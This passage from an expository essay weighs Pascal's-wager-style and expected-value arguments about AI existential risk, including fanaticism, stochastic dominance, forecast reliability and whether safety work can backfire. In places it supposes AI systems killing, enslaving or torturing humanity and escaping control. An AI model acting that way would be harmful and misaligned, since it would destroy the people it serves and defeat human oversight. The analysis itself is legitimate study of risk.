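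Bostrom also gave a more conservative estimate of 10¹⁶ lives, which leaves out space settlement and minds that run as software. On this estimate, reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, saves 10⁸ expected lives, so his stated figure of a hundred times a million lives is correct. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that such estimates are inflated, and begins with cumulative risk. Avoiding a catastrophe this century saves the whole future only if no later catastrophe destroys it. Suppose each century has 10 billion lives and a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction. Humanity can then expect about 1,000 more centuries, or 10¹³ lives, a thousandth of Bostrom's lower estimate.

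Unlike the mugger, Bostrom specifies how much a precaution would lower the risk. With 10⁵⁰ expected lives at stake, a precaution that sacrifices the equivalent of one life is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 10⁻⁵⁰. People whose estimates of the reduction differ enormously would therefore agree on the precaution, which brings the argument close to dominating expectation. But they must agree that the precaution lowers the risk. If some of them may reasonably think that it raises the risk by 10⁻²⁰, the same multiplication gives an expected loss of 10³⁰ lives, and neither taking the precaution nor forgoing it has dominating expectation.

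Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) used the same kind of estimate to build a more realistic mugging. The mugger wants Pascal to buy him a pint, and appeals to the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect humanity's long-term future.

### The charge that AI risk is Pascal's wager again

In 2016 the sociologist Steve Fuller wrote in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that reasoning about existential risk is "a bit like Pascal's wager", because the size of the disaster makes up for its low probability. He connected this reasoning with a revival of the precautionary principle, which some people were applying to AI research as a whole. Fuller doubted that humans could build anything capable of killing everyone, and he thought they would probably recover from their mistakes.

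Fuller preferred the approach of Herman Kahn, a Cold War strategist who had urged planners to think about how to rebuild after a nuclear war. Such planning produced useful technology, including the internet, so he thought "we win even – and especially – if Doomsday never happens". If preparation is useful whether or not disaster strikes, this is close to an argument from dominance. The argument fails if the money would have done more good elsewhere. Preparing to rebuild is also useless if nobody survives, which is the outcome that most concerns writers on existential risk.

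The computer scientist Oren Etzioni made the comparison with Pascal more forcefully in a 2020 article for *MIT Technology Review*. He attributed to Bostrom and others the view that people must plan for very improbable disasters as if they were inevitable, and called this a silly argument that could justify almost anything. He repeated the many-gods objection, with an anti-Christian God as the rival. Etzioni proposed waiting for warning signs, which he called canaries, such as self-driving cars that match human drivers, AI doctors and AI that can hold a substantive conversation. He expected ample time after these signs to design off-switches. Ordinary chatbots have since become able to hold substantive conversations.

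Bostrom's losses are finite, however, so Etzioni needed to show that precautions are about as likely to cause a catastrophe as to prevent one. *Response to Oren Etzioni*, a point-by-point reply on the forum LessWrong, denied that the probabilities were tiny. It argued that drivers wear seatbelts even though a crash on a given day is less likely than human-level AI arriving soon. Preparation might also take many years, so it had to start before the warning signs that Etzioni called canaries appeared. Participants in another thread, *new article from oren etzioni*, suspected that Etzioni had misunderstood Bostrom.

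The seatbelt comparison replaces dominating expectation with Hacking's argument from expectation, but the reply compares the wrong probabilities. AI could arrive soon without causing a catastrophe, and a case for precaution needs an estimate of how much preparation would lower the chance of one. Etzioni's description of Bostrom is also partly fair, because Bostrom's 2013 calculation leads to almost the same advice whatever the probabilities, as long as the precaution helps. But Bostrom did not treat disaster as inevitable.

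### Leben's wager for building AI

The philosopher Derek Leben, in *Pascal’s Artificial Intelligence Wager* (2020), applied Pascal's reasoning to AI with an infinite loss. He began with a 2008 lawsuit against CERN, the European physics laboratory. A German chemist feared that its new particle collider would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Most physicists thought this extremely unlikely, but none called it impossible. To avoid having to stop every such experiment, Leben added a *plausibility threshold*, a probability that a danger must exceed before anyone counts it. The case against creating AI then has three premises:

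1. If an event has a plausible likelihood of infinite losses, its risk outweighs any finite benefit.
2. The destruction of humanity by AI would be an infinite loss.
3. It is plausible that AI will destroy humanity.

Leben finds these premises credible but thinks they leave out a second danger, that humans may be unable to survive future threats without superintelligent AI. He takes this idea from Isaac Asimov's story "The Last Question", in which humanity spreads through the universe with the help of AI. Extinction for lack of AI, which Leben calls Catastrophe β, would be as bad as extinction caused by AI, Catastrophe α. If both are above the threshold, he argues, the two infinite losses cancel, leaving only the finite benefits. These might include an end to poverty, disease and war, so Leben concludes that creating AI is the better choice.

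Hájek and Jackson report the opposite conclusion, that the risks of pursuing AI outweigh the benefits. Leben sets out this argument first, before he introduces Catastrophe β.

The cancellation does not work with ordinary infinite utilities. Let *p* be the probability of extinction if we build AI, and *q* the probability if we do not. Let *g*₁ and *g*₀ be the finite utilities of surviving with AI and without it.

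- Build AI: (*p* × −∞) + ((1 − *p*) × *g*₁) = −∞
- Do not build AI: (*q* × −∞) + ((1 − *q*) × *g*₀) = −∞

The expectations are tied however much larger *g*₁ is than *g*₀, as they were for nuclear deterrence and disarmament. Leben cannot subtract one infinity from the other to leave only the finite benefits, because the result is undefined. The argument therefore gives no reason to build AI or to refrain. Tarsney lists such ties among the defects of expected-value reasoning. Schlesinger's tie-breaker would favour whichever act makes extinction less likely, and the finite benefits would matter only if *p* and *q* were equal.

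A finite loss restores the comparison but rarely gives Leben's answer. The inequality for precautions applies again: if extinction costs *L* and building AI brings an expected finite advantage *g*, building is better when

(*p* − *q*) × *L* < *g*.

Suppose *L* is Bostrom's lower estimate of 10¹⁶ lives and *g* is worth 10¹⁰ lives, more than the number of people now alive. Building AI is then better only if it raises the probability of extinction by less than one in a million. If *p* and *q* differ by more than that in either direction, the option with the lower extinction risk is better. Leben supports the plausibility of Catastrophe β only with what he calls a personal credence, and he does not compare its probability with that of Catastrophe α.

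The threshold also creates a problem, because a danger that counts for nothing just below it has an expectation of −∞ just above it. A tiny change in someone's estimate could therefore turn a negligible worry into a reason to give up any finite benefit.

### Fanaticism and the cost of ignoring small probabilities

Leben's threshold is a version of a more general response to muggers, which is to ignore very small probabilities. This response is meant to avoid *fanaticism*, the view that any sure finite good is worse than some tiny chance of a large enough finite good. In an example from Hájek and Jackson, a donor can either save 1,000 people from malaria for certain or take a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving a billion, which saves 100,000 in expectation. Many people would still choose the certain rescue, but a fanatic must hold that even a far smaller chance would be the better choice if it could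 save enough people.

Nicholas Smith proposed in 2014 that, in any gamble, a rational agent may ignore outcomes whose probability is below some positive threshold. Monton defended ignoring small probabilities in 2019. These rules would let Pascal keep his wallet, but the threshold is hard to set. Hájek and Jackson describe a case by Kaczmarek in which a warlord will release medicine for millions of people if you hand over your wallet and it snows in Los Angeles next week. Paying her seems more reasonable than paying the mugger, although the chance of success is astronomically small.

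Discounting small probabilities also creates a problem for precautions, because each person's contribution may be tiny even when the danger is not. If a million people could each lower the risk of a catastrophe by one in a billion, together they would lower it by about one in a thousand. If a rule let each of them ignore so small an effect, none of that reduction would happen. Kosonen adds that people who discount small probabilities are open to money pumps, series of trades that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss.

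Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues that rejecting fanaticism has worse implications than accepting it. One argument starts with a sure good and repeatedly makes it slightly less likely but much larger. If each step cuts the probability by 1 per cent and multiplies the prize by a million, each looks like an improvement, but after 1,375 steps the chance of winning is below one in a million. If each gamble is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive, the last gamble is better than the original sure good. To avoid this result, one must hold that at some step no prize, however large, makes up for a slightly smaller chance of winning it. A forum *Summary* of the paper calls such sensitivity to tiny changes in probability implausible and impractical.

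One way to avoid fanaticism is to put a ceiling on utility, so that extra happy lives count for less as the total approaches it. Wilkinson also argues that the importance of saving a million people today may then depend on how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt. A donor might have to study ancient Egypt before choosing a charity, although nothing the donor does can affect the Egyptians.

Beckstead and Thomas reach a similar result without endorsing fanaticism. According to Hájek and Jackson, they show that we must accept fanaticism, be implausibly averse to risk, or have intransitive preferences. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) examines their argument and one of Wilkinson's and finds plausible principles both for and against fanaticism. Principles that together support fanaticism in finite cases contradict one another when applied to gambles with infinitely many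 possible outcomes. Wilkinson has since defended the Egyptian argument against Russell in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

Fanatics also face a money pump. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands tails and receives a prize that doubles with every toss. The game's expected value is infinite, though every prize is finite. Fanatics can construct a similar game that they prefer to any prize it might pay. Whatever they win, they would pay a little to exchange it for a new ticket. This is a serious objection to fanaticism, but discounters face a money pump too, so exploitability alone cannot settle the dispute.

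Better arithmetic for infinite values doesn't settle the matter either. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) sets out ways to compare infinite options but acknowledges that these methods are still fanatical, meaning that they rank an arbitrarily small chance of an infinitely valuable outcome above every finite one. Since large finite values cause similar trouble, as in Bostrom's mugging, the paper suggests that the solution is unlikely to lie in how we treat infinity.

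### Tarsney's use of stochastic dominance

Tarsney offers a way to decline extreme gambles without choosing a cut-off. One option *stochastically dominates* another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach at least one. This differs from Hacking's dominance, which compares outcomes state by state and needs no probabilities. A fair coin shows the difference:

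| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1 | 3 |
| Option B | 2 | 1 |

Neither option dominates in Hacking's sense, because B is better on heads and A is better on tails. But A stochastically dominates B, since both are certain to yield at least 1 and have an even chance of yielding at least 2, while only A can yield 3. Stochastic dominance also differs from dominating expectation, where an act does at least as well on every admissible set of probabilities, with the utilities fixed. A stochastically dominant option does at least as well with the probabilities fixed, whatever the utilities are, as long as better outcomes have higher ones.

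On its own, stochastic dominance rarely decides between a safe option and a gamble. Tarsney's addition is *background uncertainty*, uncertainty about how much value the world contains regardless of what we choose. Suppose that this total is spread over about a million units, so that each additional unit raises the chance of reaching a given level by about one in a million. Compare three options:

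- A sure gain of 1 unit raises that chance by about one in a million.
- A 1 in 1,000 chance of 2,000 units raises it by about 1/1,000 × 2,000/1,000,000, or two in a million.
- A one-in-a-billion chance of any prize raises it by at most one in a billion.

The second option beats the first at these levels, and with a suitable spread of background uncertainty it can beat it at every level, which makes it rationally required. The third cannot stochastically dominate the first, however large its prize, because it does worse at these levels. Tarsney concludes that we must often follow expected value when the probabilities are moderate, but may decline gambles that depend on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs. On this view, Bostrom's reduction of 10⁻²⁰ could be worth pursuing without being obligatory.

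The rule also gives a more definite answer to Leben's problem. Building AI stochastically dominates not building it if building makes extinction no more likely and life with AI is better for the survivors, but not if building makes extinction more likely. Leben's conclusion therefore depends on comparing the two extinction risks, which his cancellation was supposed to make unnecessary.

Tarsney's proposal has two limits. It assumes precise probabilities, so it gives no guidance to people who have a range of estimates. It also depends on caring about the total value in the world, and the amount of background uncertainty affects which gambles are required and which are optional.

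The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, argues that fanaticism should prevail for people who are unsure which view of risk is right. "Dominates" here is closer in meaning to swamping than to dominance in Hacking's or Tarsney's sense. If fanaticism prevails because the most is at stake on that view, the argument already gives high stakes the kind of priority that opponents of fanaticism reject. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, defends a middle position, on which rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and anti-fanaticism. He argues that even a minimal principle of rationality often requires us in practice to rank options by expected value, and so sometimes to give great weight to small probabilities, though we keep some freedom in sufficiently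 extreme cases.

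## AI arguments from substantial probabilities, 2023 to 2026

The dispute over fanaticism concerns tiny probabilities, and many people who call for precaution about AI deny that the probabilities they rely on are tiny. Olle Häggström, who had answered the comparison with Pascal in 2016, returned to it in a footnote in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He was wary of calling the probability of an AI catastrophe "nonzero", because readers take that to mean very small. His own estimate for the next 100 years was close to the 10 per cent that the philosopher Toby Ord had published in 2020.

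Such estimates are now common. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent. The writer of the blog post *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* put the same question to people working in AI safety and heard answers of 10, 20 and 50 per cent, and sometimes 99. Nobody argued from a one-in-a-sextillion chance and septillions of future lives. People who think the danger is negligible rarely take such jobs, so these answers overstate the general level of worry. The writer's own guess is 1 per cent, roughly the chance that a person has red hair, and people reason about chances of that size all the time.

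Some writers still compare these arguments to Pascal's wager. Cory Doctorow's essay *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (Pluralistic, 2026) describes a public discussion with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Bengio insisted that the mere possibility of superhuman AI doing terrible things made it irresponsible not to act, which struck Doctorow as Pascal's reasoning applied to AI. But Doctorow also describes Bengio as very certain that such AI is coming, and someone that certain doesn't need Pascal's reasoning.

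### From a low threshold to even odds

Some arguments for precaution do not require a high probability of disaster. Price (2023), a philosopher, argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that had urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Price uses commercial aviation to suggest how low the threshold should be. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, roughly one flight in 10 million has a serious accident. He offers this rate as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the human species.

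The burden of proof then falls mostly on those who dismiss the danger, who must be almost certain they are right. Such confidence can be badly misplaced. NASA's managers told the inquiry into the 1986 *Challenger* disaster that they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 space shuttle launches. The physicist Richard Feynman surveyed engineers, who estimated the risk at closer to one in 100.

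Price's rule, like the weaker principle that Stich considered for recombinant DNA, leaves out a precaution's drawbacks and how much it would achieve. The rule is a good reason to investigate a danger, but it isn't enough to choose a policy.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) writes that if mathematicians can cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, that saves over eight million lives in expectation. Timothy Gowers, a British mathematician, had joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. His figure counts only people now alive (0.001 × 8.2 billion = 8.2 million) and treats the cut as 0.1 percentage points. He mentions 30 per cent as an estimate of the risk that some circles would not find extreme. If mathematicians instead removed a thousandth of a 30 per cent risk, they would save about 2.5 million lives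 in expectation.

Bostrom's 10⁻²⁰ reduction in risk would save less than a ten-billionth of a life among people now living, so his argument needs 10⁵⁰ future lives. Gowers can leave out future generations because his reduction is 10¹⁷ times larger. However, he offers that figure as a supposition and says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular view of the risk.

Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, calls for a pause in AI development in a *TIME* essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026). Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent, without claiming that the figure is precise. It reflects several basic disagreements about AI that Irving expects to stay unresolved until it is too late to change course.

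This is uncomfortably close to Pascal's step from ignorance to even odds, the premise that Hacking called monstrous. But Irving gives reasons, about what AI systems will be able to do, what they will want and how people will respond. And a case for precaution may not need a probability anywhere near one half.

### One precaution in all three forms

Writers on AI risk do not generally use Hacking's names, so matching their arguments to his three forms is a reconstruction. An example shows what each form requires. AI is "dangerous" here if it will cause a catastrophe unless something prevents it. Let *q* be the probability that AI is dangerous. Suppose that the catastrophe would be a loss of 1,000 units and that taking a precaution is a loss of 1 unit. If AI is dangerous, the precaution reduces the expected loss from catastrophe by a fifth, from 1,000 to 800.

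| | AI is dangerous (*q*) | AI is safe (1 − *q*) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the precaution | −801 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −1,000 | 0 |

Neither act dominates, because the precaution is better in the first column and, like the libertine's piety, worse in the second.

The expectations are

- Take the precaution: (*q* × −801) + ((1 − *q*) × −1) = −800*q* − 1
- Do nothing: (*q* × −1,000) + ((1 − *q*) × 0) = −1,000*q*

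By the argument from expectation, the precaution is better when 200*q* is greater than 1, that is, when *q* is above 0.5 per cent. Irving's 50 per cent is a hundred times that threshold.

Whether the precaution has dominating expectation depends on which probabilities a reasonable person may hold. If they range from 0.01 to 0.5, it does, because even at 0.01 the expected loss is 9 with the precaution and 10 without it. If the range starts at 0.001, it does not, because at that probability the expected loss is 1.8 with the precaution and 1 without it.

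In general, the threshold is the precaution's cost divided by the loss it would avert if AI is dangerous. A precaution that cost 100 units and still averted a fifth of the danger would be justified only if *q* exceeded 0.5, and one that cost 1 unit but averted only a hundredth would require *q* to exceed 0.1. Raising the catastrophic loss to a million units lowers the original threshold to 0.000005. An advocate who doesn't rely on astronomical stakes like Bostrom's has to defend both the probability of danger and the precaution's effect.

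Relabelling the columns seems to reverse the result:

| | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Take the precaution | −1,001 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −1,000 | 0 |

Doing nothing is now better by one unit in each column, so it appears to dominate. By the same reasoning, a driver should never pay for brakes, since the money is wasted if the car crashes and unnecessary if it doesn't. The mistake is to treat "catastrophe" as a state even though its probability depends on the act chosen. That probability is *q* if people do nothing and 0.8*q* if they take the precaution, so the expectations are again −1,000*q* and −800*q* − 1. Doing nothing fails Hájek's stricter test, superdominance, because its worst result (−1,000) is far below the best result of taking the precaution (−1).

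### Precautions with nothing to lose

An argument from dominance would need a precaution that has no downside even if AI is safe, and such arguments are rare. The forum post *You don't have to be an AI doomer to support AI safety* grants that too much caution would slow innovation, but treats this as a finite loss and sets it against the "near-infinite loss" of extinction. Because the post admits a downside, it relies on the size of the stakes, as Pascal's third argument does. A commenter on another forum post, *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, also conceded a downside, arguing that people would have a thousand years to correct an excess of caution but no chance to correct extinction. That post notes Bostrom's point that advanced AI might help with other existential risks, in which case delay could be fatal too, as in Leben's second catastrophe.

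*The Philosophical Bet We All Need to Make* (2025) does claim a gain either way. It urges people to prepare philosophically and culturally for AI, because even if AI never brings the expected transformation, they will have done some healthy reflection. This may well be true, but the argument is about coping with AI and doesn't support restricting it.

Two critics of extinction forecasts come closer to an argument from dominance than most advocates of precaution do. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) want governments to choose policies that help on balance "even if the risk is negligible". One reader commented that the policies should also help if the risk is high. A policy that met both conditions would dominate doing nothing. In the example, a precaution with a side benefit of 1 unit instead of a cost would yield −799 if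 AI is dangerous and 1 if it is safe, which is better than doing nothing in both cases. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that such policies exist, but they do not count restrictions on AI development among them.

Some critics say that talking about extinction draws attention away from present harms such as bias and misinformation. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, find this largely unsupported. Interest in present harms has held steady or grown alongside the talk of extinction, and recent American legislation deals with deepfakes and fraud. They accept that some trade-offs are likely, since cleaning bias out of training data, for example, may do nothing to prevent extinction. Even a small trade-off rules out an argument from dominance, though it hardly affects a comparison of expected values.

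### Unreliable probabilities

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe that range from 10 to 20 per cent, given by the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, to 99.99 per cent, given by the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess".

Narayanan and Kapoor explain why the guesses are hard to improve. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but extinction by AI has no comparable record. Astronomers can calculate the chance of a devastating asteroid impact from a physical model, but nobody has such a model of technology and politics. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, and a good record on other questions does not show that someone judges rare disasters well. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows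 every true probability and another who also knows them but never gives a forecast below 1 per cent. Showing that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

The result of the worked example changes between a probability of 1 per cent and one of 0.1 per cent, and published estimates fall on both sides of its threshold. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the probability of extinction by AI before 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters, who have strong prediction records. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites another study in which the estimates of a sceptical group and a concerned group differed by a factor of 250.

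| Estimate | *q* | Expected loss with the precaution | Expected loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group (Lohn) | 0.001 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Median superforecaster (Narayanan and Kapoor) | 0.0038 | 4.04 | 3.8 |
| Median AI expert (Narayanan and Kapoor) | 0.03 | 25 | 30 |
| Concerned group (Lohn) | 0.25 | 201 | 250 |
| Irving | 0.5 | 401 | 500 |

If all five estimates are reasonable, the precaution does not have dominating expectation. However, the tournament predates four years of rapid progress in AI, and the figures may not measure *q* exactly. Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers pointed out that policymakers need to know what difference a policy makes, and found it unclear how forecasts of doom account for this. The reader had the impression that forecasters imagine AI growing more capable without growing safer, in which case their forecasts would be close to *q*. If the superforecasters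 instead assumed that governments would take the precaution, their *q* would be 0.0038 divided by 0.8, or 0.00475, which is still just below the threshold.

Lohn would ask experts for more than one number. If a die has three visible faces, one with a star and two blank, a person who goes by those faces might give a star a probability of 1/3. The evidence for a star covers one face in six, which Lohn calls a Belief of 1/6. The evidence against it covers two faces, which leaves a Plausibility of 4/6. An expert who gives AI extinction a probability of 0.25 might likewise have a Belief of 0.001 and a Plausibility of 0.997, with the gap between them representing ignorance. Lohn warns that the two numbers are not always limits on a probability. If they are limits here, the expert's range extends below the threshold of 0.005, and the precaution lacks dominating expectation even though 0.25 is fifty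 times that threshold.

Narayanan and Kapoor see a problem of legitimacy as well as accuracy. They hold that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is close to requiring an argument from dominating expectation, because a policy meets that standard only if no one who holds an admissible probability has grounds to reject it. They therefore put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, while Price puts it on those who dismiss the danger.

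Unreliable estimates do not favour inaction by default. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and a reader objected that this too is a forecast. An article on Lawfare, a site about law and security, says that governments have long regulated genetic modification and prepared for pandemics without being able to calculate the risks precisely. But governments can do this more easily when the measure costs little. For a precaution that costs 1 unit, Price's burden seems fairer. At a cost of 100 units, the threshold is one half, so only people about as worried as Irving would be in favour, and Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for justification is much harder to dismiss.

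### One person's share of the reduction

A danger can be large even if one person has very little influence on it. An AI safety worker commenting on *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* raised this point as a better version of the charge that choosing a career in AI safety means giving in to Pascal's mugger. This version would apply to individuals even if society's precautions were plainly sensible.

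Gowers's supposition illustrates the scale. If a thousand mathematicians contributed equally to a cut of 0.1 percentage points, each would lower the risk by one in a million and save about 8,200 lives in expectation. People often act on chances of about that size, and most people think this responsible. Pilots rehearse for engine failures that bring down far fewer than one flight in a million, and citizens vote in elections where their chance of casting the deciding vote is no better.

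Accident records and election results support the small probabilities in aviation and voting, but nothing similar supports the estimate for a mathematician. If Gowers's supposition were too high by a factor of a thousand, each share would be one in a billion, equivalent to saving about eight lives. That would still be a good result for a career, but other careers might save more, and choosing between them would depend on an estimate that nobody knows how to check.

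### Safety measures that backfire

In the arguments so far, precaution has always reduced the expected harm. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, describe how a precaution could increase it. In their example, a climber who is certain to fall asks for chalk when she is four feet off the ground. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a likely death. They argue that AI safety work may have the same effect. Safety measures do harm if a serious failure is bound to happen, failures get worse as AI grows more powerful, and the measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.

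Cappelen and colleagues consider several replies. Optimists expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows, but safety measures depend on fallible people and need near-perfect control to prevent destruction, which takes very little. Others would try to make the eventual failure less severe, but that faces the same obstacles. Still others point to what people would learn from the first failure, or to the benefits of AI before it. Cappelen and colleagues find those benefits too speculative to rely on.

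The worry applies even if the precaution is not certain to fail. Suppose that it still lowers the probability of catastrophe, *q*, by a fifth, but that any catastrophe it fails to prevent causes a loss of 1,250 instead of 1,000. The expected loss with the precaution is then (0.8*q* × 1,250) + 1 = 1,000*q* + 1, compared with 1,000*q* for doing nothing. Doing nothing is better whatever *q* is, so a 25 per cent increase in damage is enough to give it dominating expectation, and a higher estimate of the danger would not help the precaution's supporters.

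How much this objection matters depends on the precaution and on the catastrophe. Chalk keeps the climber going, but Irving's pause would stop the climb, and Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on some AI research as a possible implication. If the original loss of 1,000 already stands for extinction, it is hard to see how a later failure could be a quarter worse. Cappelen and colleagues reply that an AI might enslave and torture people instead of killing them, but they accept that if there is a maximum amount of damage, their argument stops applying once a failure would cause that much. Their objection is most serious for safety work that makes AI easier to sell and so speeds up its development.

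### Single decisions and a long series

In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh raises two doubts about waiting for an accident to frighten governments into a ban, which may be tempting if early failures are milder. The accident would have to be bad enough to provoke a ban but not bad enough to end humanity, and a regulator who deliberately let it happen would be using the victims as a mere means.

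Vredenburgh doubts that the precautionary principle would produce a ban either. Under the principle, a decision-maker should avoid policies with a sufficient likelihood of very serious harm, but it is left open whether to judge each decision separately or all of them together. If a regulator blocks any release with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, and companies release a thousand AI systems that each add a 1 in 10,000 chance, every release is allowed but the combined risk is about 9.5 per cent. Vredenburgh expects politicians to judge each decision separately, as they have with climate change. Price's limit of one in 10 million has the same problem, because it comes from a rate per flight and nobody has said what the equivalent of a flight is for AI.

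An argument from expectation avoids this inconsistency because it has no cut-off below which it ignores a risk. If a catastrophe would be a loss of 1,000 units, each release has an expected loss of 0.1 units. If each release brings benefits worth 0.05 units, the regulator should refuse both the single release and the whole series. If each brings 0.2 units, the regulator should allow both, since the series has benefits of 200 units and an expected loss of about 95.
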